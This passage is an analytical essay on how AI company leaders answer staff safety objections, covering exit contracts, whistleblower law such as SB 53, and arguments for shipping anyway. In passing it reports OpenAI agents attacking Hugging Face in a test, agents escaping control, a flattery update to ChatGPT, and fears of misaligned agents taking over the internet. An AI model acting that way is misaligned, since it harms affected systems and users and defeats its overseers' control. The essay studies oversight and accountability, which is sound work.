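On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. OpenAI could still pressure them in one way, by excluding them from sales of its equity. The equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders could normally sell only in sales the company arranged, and units they could not sell were worth little in the meantime. OpenAI told staff that former employees could take part in these sales, but when five senators asked it that July to give up the power to exclude critics, it only repeated that it had never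 canceled vested equity.

Also in July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC has not announced any penalty.

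The contracts count as restricting speech, although OpenAI asked everyone who left to sign, not only people who had objected to something. OpenAI reversed its policy mostly because of publicity, not to accommodate objectors. It made the much larger change, releasing people who had already signed, only after both Vox articles. Altman wrote that his team had been correcting the standard papers for about a month, so that work started around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. If his refusal prompted it, the revised form was a small concession to someone inside the company, though he was objecting to a contract and not to a dangerous product.

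### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter usually known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The letter argued that AI companies know far more about their systems' dangers than they are required to tell governments, and that their employees are therefore among the few people who can hold them to account.

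The last and most controversial of the signatories' four requests was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body existed, staff should use it first.

Joshua Achiam, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, called this request "obviously crazy". He argued that AI companies had long let their staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that nobody would leak secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to leak, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would learn less about the dangers they were supposed to catch. This is a good argument against letting individuals decide when to leak, but it is weaker against the letter's second request, because researchers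 could report a secret to a trustworthy outside body without publishing it.

Neel Nanda, the current Google DeepMind employee, said he had no particular complaint about his employers and signed the letter because every company building such powerful AI should have to earn public trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of the letter. Google declined to comment on it and has made no comparable public promise.

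| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts or financial penalties that stop people from criticizing the company over risks | Dropped the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former staff | Promised in October 2024 that non-disparagement clauses would not cover safety concerns |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous hotline and a published Raising Concerns Policy, but no independent body | Anonymous reports of breaches of its safety policy, but no independent body |
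| A culture of open criticism | Promised, but disputed since the dismissals of autumn 2026 | Two senior employees publicly backed a colleague's warning in September 2026 |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No | No |

In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some former employees had signed severance agreements with non-disparagement clauses. He said that they were free to disclose this and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

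### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his posts, in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

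Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He had also come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

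No public account describes Coxon warning his managers before he resigned. He had signed the July letter on pacing, but so had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's leaders therefore knew about his fears and shared many of them. Unlike them, he thought the company should not keep building in the meantime. Unless he told someone in charge this privately, his resignation was a public protest rather than an internal safety objection.

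Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure. Huamani (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two employees gave the fullest answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are.

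There is no sign that Anthropic punished either man, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion and their posts were unlikely to help the sale. OpenAI's old exit contract would have forbidden a former employee to write anything similar. But neither man called on Anthropic to stop, and its own executives had already warned about rogue AI, so the posts were easier to tolerate than an attack on a particular launch would have been.

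Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity, none of which would have vested until six months. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic seem more valuable. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticized OpenAI at least as harshly.

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. He had urged AI researchers who stayed in their jobs to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). One House Democrat wanted Congress to act "with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention, which AI companies' chief executives increased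 by calling for a slowdown themselves. Coxon was also due to testify alongside representatives of AI companies at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to speak about a package of safety bills. Politicians responded more visibly than Anthropic, which has not publicly changed any plan in response to his resignation.

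### What the law protects

Suppose a tester warns her manager that a new model could help hackers shut down a power grid, and he releases it anyway and fires her. If no law required the company to test the model or hold it back, ordinary whistleblower law probably won't help her, because she reported a danger but not a crime, though it would better protect a colleague who reported $40 of unpaid overtime.

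Lawmakers built whistleblower laws around illegal acts because a court can decide whether a company broke a rule, while "dangerous" is often a matter of opinion. An employer could hardly dismiss anyone if every disagreement about risk gave the employee legal protection. The Right to Warn signatories replied that governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them, so a company could take those risks without breaking the law.

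California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish or silence an employee whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The employee can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The report must concern one of two things:

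- A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
- A violation of SB 53 itself.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an executive who skips a test promised in the framework may now be breaking the law. An employee outside the safety staff who reports this can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. But companies can still write vague frameworks, or weaken them later if they publish their reasons.

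The largest developers must also let these safety employees report concerns anonymously and must give them monthly updates. But SB 53 does not cover contractors, most engineers, or anyone who goes to a journalist, an outside researcher or the public. The table applies the law to some of the known warnings, assuming it had been in force when each was made.

| Warning | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
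| Testers' complaints about GPT-4o's single week of testing, 2024 | Probably, if they reported that OpenAI was breaking its own framework |
| Shane Jones's reports about Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | No, because he tested it as a personal project and the harm was too small |
| Testers' doubts about the update that flattered users, 2025 | Almost certainly not, because the harm comes one user at a time |
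| Two employees' emails about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly, depending on their jobs and the danger they described |
| Coxon's posts, 2026 | No, because he made them in public |

Coxon needed this protection less than the others, since an employer can't fire someone who has already resigned. People who leave mainly need a contract that lets them talk. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, but it doesn't prohibit OpenAI or any other company from paying a departing researcher not to criticize the company in public.

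The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would let them report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law. Workers could not sign these rights away, and those who won their cases could get their jobs back with double back pay. Neither house appears to have passed the bill, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

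## The case for shipping anyway: competition and iterative deployment

Leaders who release a model despite internal safety objections tend to argue either that competitors will soon release something similar anyway, or that releasing successive models to the public lets the company learn from their use, a policy called iterative deployment. An executive can hold either view while accepting that the danger is real.

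### The competitive argument

Anthropic, which built its reputation on caution, has published one of the most careful versions of the competitive argument. Its original policy on catastrophic risks committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

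For a single launch, the argument is that a rival will release a comparable system within weeks or months, so waiting would do little to reduce the danger to the public. A company that waits loses customers, and with them money for safety research. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the best models, and some of its influence over the rest of the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices, and that the effect is strongest when Anthropic is ahead.

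If these arguments are right, an employee who wants the company to hold back a product must show both that it is risky and that waiting would leave the public safer, given what rivals would do in the meantime.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates in 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). In an internal email that The New York Times reported on in 2023, Sam Schillace, another technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that its lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks.

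### Do the premises hold?

Leads in AI have been short. GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek took only about four months to release a comparable model. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator recalled that a year earlier Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI, which had since declared a "code red", according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum. By September Anthropic was winning the race, in the view of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

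Short leads support the claim that a rival will soon catch up, but they weaken the claim that falling behind is disastrous. Anthropic had a working chatbot in summer 2022, months before ChatGPT, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. It was nonetheless ahead four years later. However, falling behind could become more damaging. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The first company to automate its research might gain a permanent lead.

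A rival also isn't always about to launch. Google did open Bard to the public six weeks after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, but Google was hurrying because of ChatGPT and Bing, so Microsoft helped bring about the competition it feared. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o a day before Google demonstrated a similar talking assistant, which Google didn't release until August. OpenAI would probably have lost publicity but few customers by waiting a few weeks. It didn't mention a rival when it explained the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

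The claim that delay prevents little harm is strongest for dangers that one careless company can cause alone. If a rival's model already gives terrorists usable instructions for a weapon, a second company's safeguards protect few people. The claim is much weaker for faults specific to one product. The flattery, for example, came largely from how OpenAI had trained that version of GPT-4o, and a rival's launch would not have given ChatGPT's users the same problem.

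Executives who make this claim also tend to overlook that testers usually want a delay so that something can be repaired. Suppose a fault hurts 1,000 of a company's users a month, and a rival's product has the same fault. If the company launches now and repairs the fault after three months, 3,000 people get hurt. If it spends a month on repairs first, all its users might go to the rival for that month, and 1,000 of them get hurt. If half of them then stay with the rival, another 1,000 get hurt over the next two months. The delay still spares 1,000 people, even though the rival didn't wait.

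The evidence that companies use their influence for safety is mixed. Good practices do spread. OpenAI acknowledged in its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But OpenAI executives reportedly refused the superalignment team's requests for chips while the company's revenue and computing power were growing fast. In August 2024 the company also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on all the largest developers, saying it preferred federal rules. A leader who says that only competition prevents caution should generally want rules that bind competitors too. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

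The argument that rivals will launch anyway is least convincing when every company makes it. Each is right that the others will launch, because the others expect the same of it. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to delay a launch by a month. A company that waits alone loses $200 million of business to the other, and launching early costs $50 million in repairs and lawsuits. Each company does better by launching, whatever the other does, but if both launch, each is $50 million worse off than if both had waited, and the public suffers too. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a good reason for an agreement or a law, but executives can't treat their rivals' haste as fixed when it depends partly on how fast their own company moves.

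Anthropic conceded in its February policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It changed its commitment because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Leads are short, so this promise may rarely apply.

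### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote the competitive argument into its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had really changed. It also set a condition on overall risk and promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain stricter than the rival.

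The clause requires evidence that a rival has already acted, so a rumor that Google will present something on Tuesday wouldn't be enough. Executives seem to have applied a lower standard to launch dates.

The conditions may still restrain OpenAI less than they appear to. Once anyone can use a rival's dangerous model, weakening OpenAI's safeguards may add little to the overall risk, so the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet. The main limit left is the promise to stay stricter than the rival, which is easy to keep if the rival is careless. If the rival blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle go from blocking 99% to 25%. The rival could even be the developer of an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards altogether.

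OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce a relaxation at this step, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

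### The argument for iterative deployment

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and then reported no strong evidence of any. By 2023, it favored regular releases. In a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that releasing less powerful systems first would help avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

The case for iterative deployment has three parts. Millions of users try things that no tester would think of, so they find faults that tests miss. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should do limited harm, and the company can withdraw it. Gradual releases also give schools, employers and governments time to adapt while AI is still fairly weak.

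Amodei's account of changing his mind gives this some support. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give safety researchers a great deal to study. That is a good reason to have built more capable models, but a weaker reason to have sold them, since researchers can study unreleased models.

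People who use a model find faults that tests miss. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. But a company learns only from faults it notices and takes seriously. Microsoft launched Bing Chat even though users in India had already complained about a test chatbot's hostile replies. ChatGPT's users liked its flattery, so their ratings helped hide the problem.

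Experience is also a poor guide to disasters that haven't happened. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its framework that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before they occur. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the policy, objects that the company has stopped explicitly planning for "unknown unknowns" and will now revise the framework only once such dangers become known.

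Releasing AI in small steps can keep harm small and reversible, but it doesn't always. OpenAI can restore an earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, but it can't recall an open-weight model. A small update can also do a lot of damage when many people use it. If an update seriously harms one user in a million and 500 million people use it, 500 people get hurt, and restoring the old version doesn't heal them. Trial and error works worst for dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and those are the only dangers OpenAI's framework tracks.

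**Society gains time to adapt.** Lawmakers and teachers have probably learned more from using chatbots than they would have from reading about them. But a launch can make rivals hurry, which leaves less time before the next, more capable model. OpenAI's own forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4's release by six months would slow the race.

Iterative deployment also offers no protection against harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had decided to release them. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and some for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. But in September 2026 Altman acknowledged that companies' older safety policies had focused mainly on releasing finished models (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI now writes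 a safety case before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

A defender of iterative deployment could argue that the whole industry learned from the breach with fairly little harm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, so the defender could say it was better to see the problem now. That's a fair point about the industry, but a weaker defense of OpenAI, because two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly.

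### Rejecting an objection without examining it

Both arguments can be good reasons to reject a particular objection. Suppose a tester finds that a new voice assistant sometimes sends messages to the wrong contact. An executive might reply that this happens once in 50,000 messages, that a rival's assistant launching on Thursday does it more often, and that engineers can fix the problem within two days of launch. The tester can check each claim and might find that one is wrong.

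If the executive says only that rivals won't wait, or that users will find any problems, the tester has nothing to check. The executive could dismiss every later objection, however serious, with the same reply. Schillace's category of "things that can be fixed later" is sensible, but somebody has to examine a problem before deciding that it belongs there.

OpenAI's leaders partly examined the objection to GPT-4o's testing schedule, since they had an older model ready in case the tests went badly. The executives who received the 2026 emails about monitoring gave only one known answer, that the tests had to move quickly.

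Iterative deployment is an especially poor answer to someone who wants two more weeks before release, because a company can still release a model in stages after the delay. The same argument supports a tester who proposes starting with fewer users or leaving out the riskiest feature.

### What leaders said in 2026 about slowing down

At Davos in January, Amodei said he wished AI would arrive more slowly. "Well, you could just slow down," the moderator replied. Amodei answered that the United States' adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the US stopped selling them chips, he said, only "competition between me and Demis" would remain, which he was very confident the two could work out. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also thought a slightly slower pace might be good but said it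 would require coordination.

Leaders went much further on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Amodei published an essay saying that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed him within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI couldn't push much further on capabilities without more progress on alignment and understanding what its models were doing. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies "cannot let egos or incentives for profit" get in the way.

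Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because antitrust law restricts some cooperation between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Without such agreements, he argued, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

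Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. He thought shifting the company's focus to safety would be worth the downsides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Skeptics suspected self-interest. Karpf noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown. An agreed slowdown might help the leader keep its position. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI postponed its share sale, citing safety work. It paused training again later that month, but only after another escape. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both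 infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law to limit its speed.

The leaders conceded much of what objectors had been saying. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and Altman's remark about capabilities resembles the complaint Jan Leike made when he left OpenAI in 2024. But these concessions were about the industry in general, and none of the leaders is known to have said that a particular employee was right about a particular launch.

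Their statements give limited support to the claim that no company can slow down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, and OpenAI's pauses showed that it could do so for weeks. It is more plausible that no company can slow down alone for a year or more without losing its place to others. However, OpenAI didn't need an agreement with Google or China to give the GPT-4o testers the extra time they wanted for a single launch, or to provide the better monitoring that two employees requested in an email to its executives.

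## How far the public record can be trusted

Outsiders usually learn how AI companies' leaders answered an objection because someone involved was unhappy enough to talk. These cases may differ systematically from the ones that stay private. If so, the resulting selection bias could make leaders look much worse than they are, or better.

### How a dispute becomes public

| Route | Disputes it favors | Example |
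|---|---|---|
| Leak to a journalist | Recent ones that make several people angry and are easy to explain | The emails about monitoring at OpenAI |
| Resignation | Long disagreements involving people who can afford to leave | Jan Leike's complaint about computing power |
| Dismissal | Personal conflicts between an objector and managers | Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo |
| Lawsuit | Ones that cost somebody money or followed an injury | The Raine family's case over GPT-4o |
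| Official inquiry | Ones connected to a visible incident | California's case over the Hugging Face breach |
| Company statement | Ones that ended well, or that outsiders already knew about | OpenAI's account of the update that flattered users |

Research on fraud suggests who is likely to speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed fewer than one might expect. People were more likely to come forward if they had inside information or stood to earn a reward. Reputation was a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

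Employees of AI companies have the inside information, but their financial incentives mostly favor keeping quiet, because they own equity in the company they would be criticizing. Journalists gain most from stories about famous companies.

### One record, several explanations

Suppose employees of an AI company raise 200 safety objections. Its leaders accommodate 140 and override the other 60 (30%). If 15% of the overrides become public but only 1% of the accommodations do, about 87% of the publicly known cases will be overrides.

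Now suppose that contracts silence most of the people who lost their arguments, so only 3% of overrides become public, while the company publicizes 5% of its accommodations. Overrides then make up only about 20% of known cases, although the leaders have behaved the same way.

| Company | Overrides | Accommodations | Known overrides | Known accommodations | Overrides as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
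| Unhappy employees talk | 60 | 140 | 9 | 1.4 | 87% |
| Contracts silence them and the company advertises | 60 | 140 | 1.8 | 7 | 20% |
| Every case is equally likely to come out (5.2%) | 173 | 27 | 9 | 1.4 | 87% |

Leaders at one company override 173 objections, almost three times as many as leaders at the other, where unhappy employees talk. Both companies produce the same public record, so nobody could tell them apart by collecting news stories.

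To work out the true ratio of overrides to accommodations, an outsider would need to know how many times as likely an override is to become public as an accommodation. The known ratio is the true ratio multiplied by that number. Where unhappy employees talk, this gives 60/140 × 15, or about 6.4 known overrides for each known accommodation. For that record to mean that leaders override most objections, overrides would have to be less than 6.4 times as likely as accommodations to become public. No AI company has published the figures needed to calculate how much more likely they are.

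### Distortions in both directions

Former employees who lost an argument tend to describe the refusal and may leave out a partial concession. A tester who asked for four more weeks and got one may remember being overruled, while the executive remembers agreeing to a delay. The tester may also not know what else the executive had to consider. News coverage can also emphasize the criticism. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) covered an essay by David Robinson, who had left OpenAI and wanted safety standards like those for nuclear power. The article also reported that OpenAI had delayed a model over safety concerns, but the headline was about Robinson's criticism.

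Confidentiality makes a company's account of a dismissal hard to disprove. OpenAI can say that the three safety researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information, and it doesn't have to reveal what the information was. Confidentiality also hurts a company with a good case, because the company can't show its evidence.

Some disputes stay hidden because employees are afraid to speak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons employees might censor themselves even when an outside reviewer asks them directly. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, and they may stand to gain if a model ships or the company's value rises. They may also realize that a record of known but unaddressed dangers could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

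How much whistleblowers suffer is uncertain. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43% to 57% of the cases it examined from several industries. Whistleblowers reported anonymously in only 13% of cases. But the researchers sampled from public lists of notable cases, which are more likely to include whistleblowers whose careers ended than those whose employers thanked them. Successful anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to appear on these lists.

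Some employees never raise their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. The 82% includes people whose concerns were about capability or accuracy as well as safety, and people who kept quiet only once. The survey is weak evidence about the leading AI companies because it is unclear how well the respondents represent their staff.

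Leaders can look more accommodating when employees keep objections to themselves. If employees have 200 concerns but are too afraid to mention the 100 that would cost the company most, leaders can accept 90 of the 100 they do hear and appear to override only 10%. If employees were afraid enough, leaders might rarely need to override an objection.

People are more likely to remember warnings that were followed by harm. Suppose testers warn about 50 launches and harm follows five of them. Journalists and lawyers will look for those five warnings, which will seem prophetic, and probably won't look for the other 45. Gretchen Krueger's early worries about OpenAI's model, for example, reached the press only after the harm to ChatGPT users became known. She may have been entirely right, but to judge how much weight executives should have given such a warning at the time, outsiders would also need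 to know how many equally serious warnings were not followed by harm.

A good outcome can also make a leader's risky decision look sound. If a launch has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, about 19 out of 20 such launches will avoid one, and the executives who approved them will seem to have had good judgment. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has traced a catastrophe to GPT-4o's week of testing is only weak evidence that a week was enough.

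### Why OpenAI dominates the record

An outsider can't rank companies by counting known disputes. Far fewer disputes have become public at xAI than at OpenAI, yet Rosie Campbell, who criticized OpenAI in court, conceded that its approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. OpenAI's leaders may still have behaved worse than their rivals. Some of the evidence against them doesn't depend on anyone's memory, including the emails about monitoring and the contracts that threatened departing employees' equity.

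The number of worried employees alone does not seem to explain why more disputes have become public at OpenAI than at Anthropic, since a much larger share of Anthropic's employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. OpenAI might still employ more people who object. It recruited staff by promising that a nonprofit would keep it honest, and people who took that promise seriously had more reason to complain when it weakened. Anthropic may also have avoided some disputes because its leaders share more of their staff's fears.

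Publicity probably accounts for much of the difference. ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known AI company, and the attempt to remove Sam Altman gave reporters a reason to find sources there. OpenAI also released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, which lets many people who know the company well speak publicly.

Lawsuits then exposed more. Elon Musk sued OpenAI partly because he had helped found it, and bereaved families sued because their relatives had used ChatGPT. Through his investigation of OpenAI, California's Attorney General learned how often the company had lost control of its agents. Other AI companies might have comparable counts of such incidents that no official has obtained.

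A lack of public disputes is more reassuring when disputes are likely to become public. Suppose a company whose leaders often override objections would have a public dispute in 60% of years, and a more careful company in 20%. A year without one is then twice as likely at the careful company (80% against 40%), so it is useful evidence that a company is careful. If secrecy cuts the rates to 6% and 2%, a year without a public dispute is almost as likely at the first company (94%) as at the careful one (98%), so it is very weak evidence.

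Google's employees talked to reporters about Timnit Gebru's dismissal and about Bard. If few serious disputes have surfaced there since, that is mild evidence that fewer have occurred, though staff may also have become more careful about talking. Less is known about Meta, but *Pacing the Frontier* lists its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, among the signatories, so at least one of its senior safety staff is worried. A lack of reported disputes at Chinese companies is the weakest evidence, because the Chinese press is censored and an employee who complained to a foreign reporter would take a much greater risk than one in California.

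A case at xAI shows how a lack of public reports can mislead. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Devin Kim joined the company in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI co-founder, rejected the safety measures he wanted for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim sued nine months later, in June 2026.

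In the meantime, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's published policy a fairly good score, 75%, for encouraging staff to speak up, because the policy promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The evaluators graded only the policy's text, so a dismissal that nobody had disclosed could not affect the score.

Kim's allegations are still unproven, and he filed them three days before the planned stock market debut of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, when bad publicity would hurt most. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. According to Kim, Musk had wanted proper safety testing and Ba disregarded Musk's instructions. If so, the objection may never have reached Musk.

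### Could fraud research supply the missing number?

Economists who study fraud face a similar problem, because they see only the frauds that are caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of an accounting firm to estimate how many go undetected.

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined these companies far more closely than others. The economists looked only at frauds that had begun before then, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

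The economists assume that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed every existing fraud among those clients. They tested the first assumption with eight measures of fraud and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. If both assumptions hold, the share of frauds normally detected equals the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if investigators found old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, they would normally catch about one in three.

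The actual estimate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower. The economists used "fraud" loosely to include allegations that companies settled out of court.

The method would be hard to apply to AI companies. The Hugging Face breach also brought sudden scrutiny to OpenAI, but OpenAI's own conduct was the cause, so comparing it with its rivals afterwards would violate the first assumption. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, whereas the economists could compare 483 clients of Andersen with 1,792 other companies. And overriding an objection is usually legal, so no regulator or court decides which cases count.

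Musk's lawsuit comes closer to an independent check on the press, because he had reasons to sue that had little to do with how often OpenAI's leaders overrode their safety staff. The trial mostly confirmed what reporters already knew, so the press may have found most of the serious disputes among OpenAI's top executives. But Musk's lawyers had access to the same reporting and probably asked about the disputes it covered. The trial also revealed little about disputes at lower levels of the company.

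Even a perfect version of the Andersen study would estimate only how many bad cases remain hidden. Judging AI leaders also requires the number of hidden accommodations, which no scandal would expose. An outside auditor could estimate both by choosing 20 launches at random and reading all the internal messages about them. If the auditor found 30 accommodations and 12 overrides, and the public had known of one accommodation and four overrides, then about 3% of the accommodations and 33% of the overrides would have been public.

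### Which evidence is less open to these distortions

Outside investigations with full access to records could be the best evidence, because investigators can find compromises as well as refusals and don't have to wait for an angry employee to come forward. Existing investigations have been too limited to provide that evidence. METR and Redwood Research studied what OpenAI's agents did, but not how managers had handled earlier warnings, and OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal. Companies have a reason to keep such investigations narrow, since the findings could be used against them in court. *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends using anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may legally share to get candid answers.

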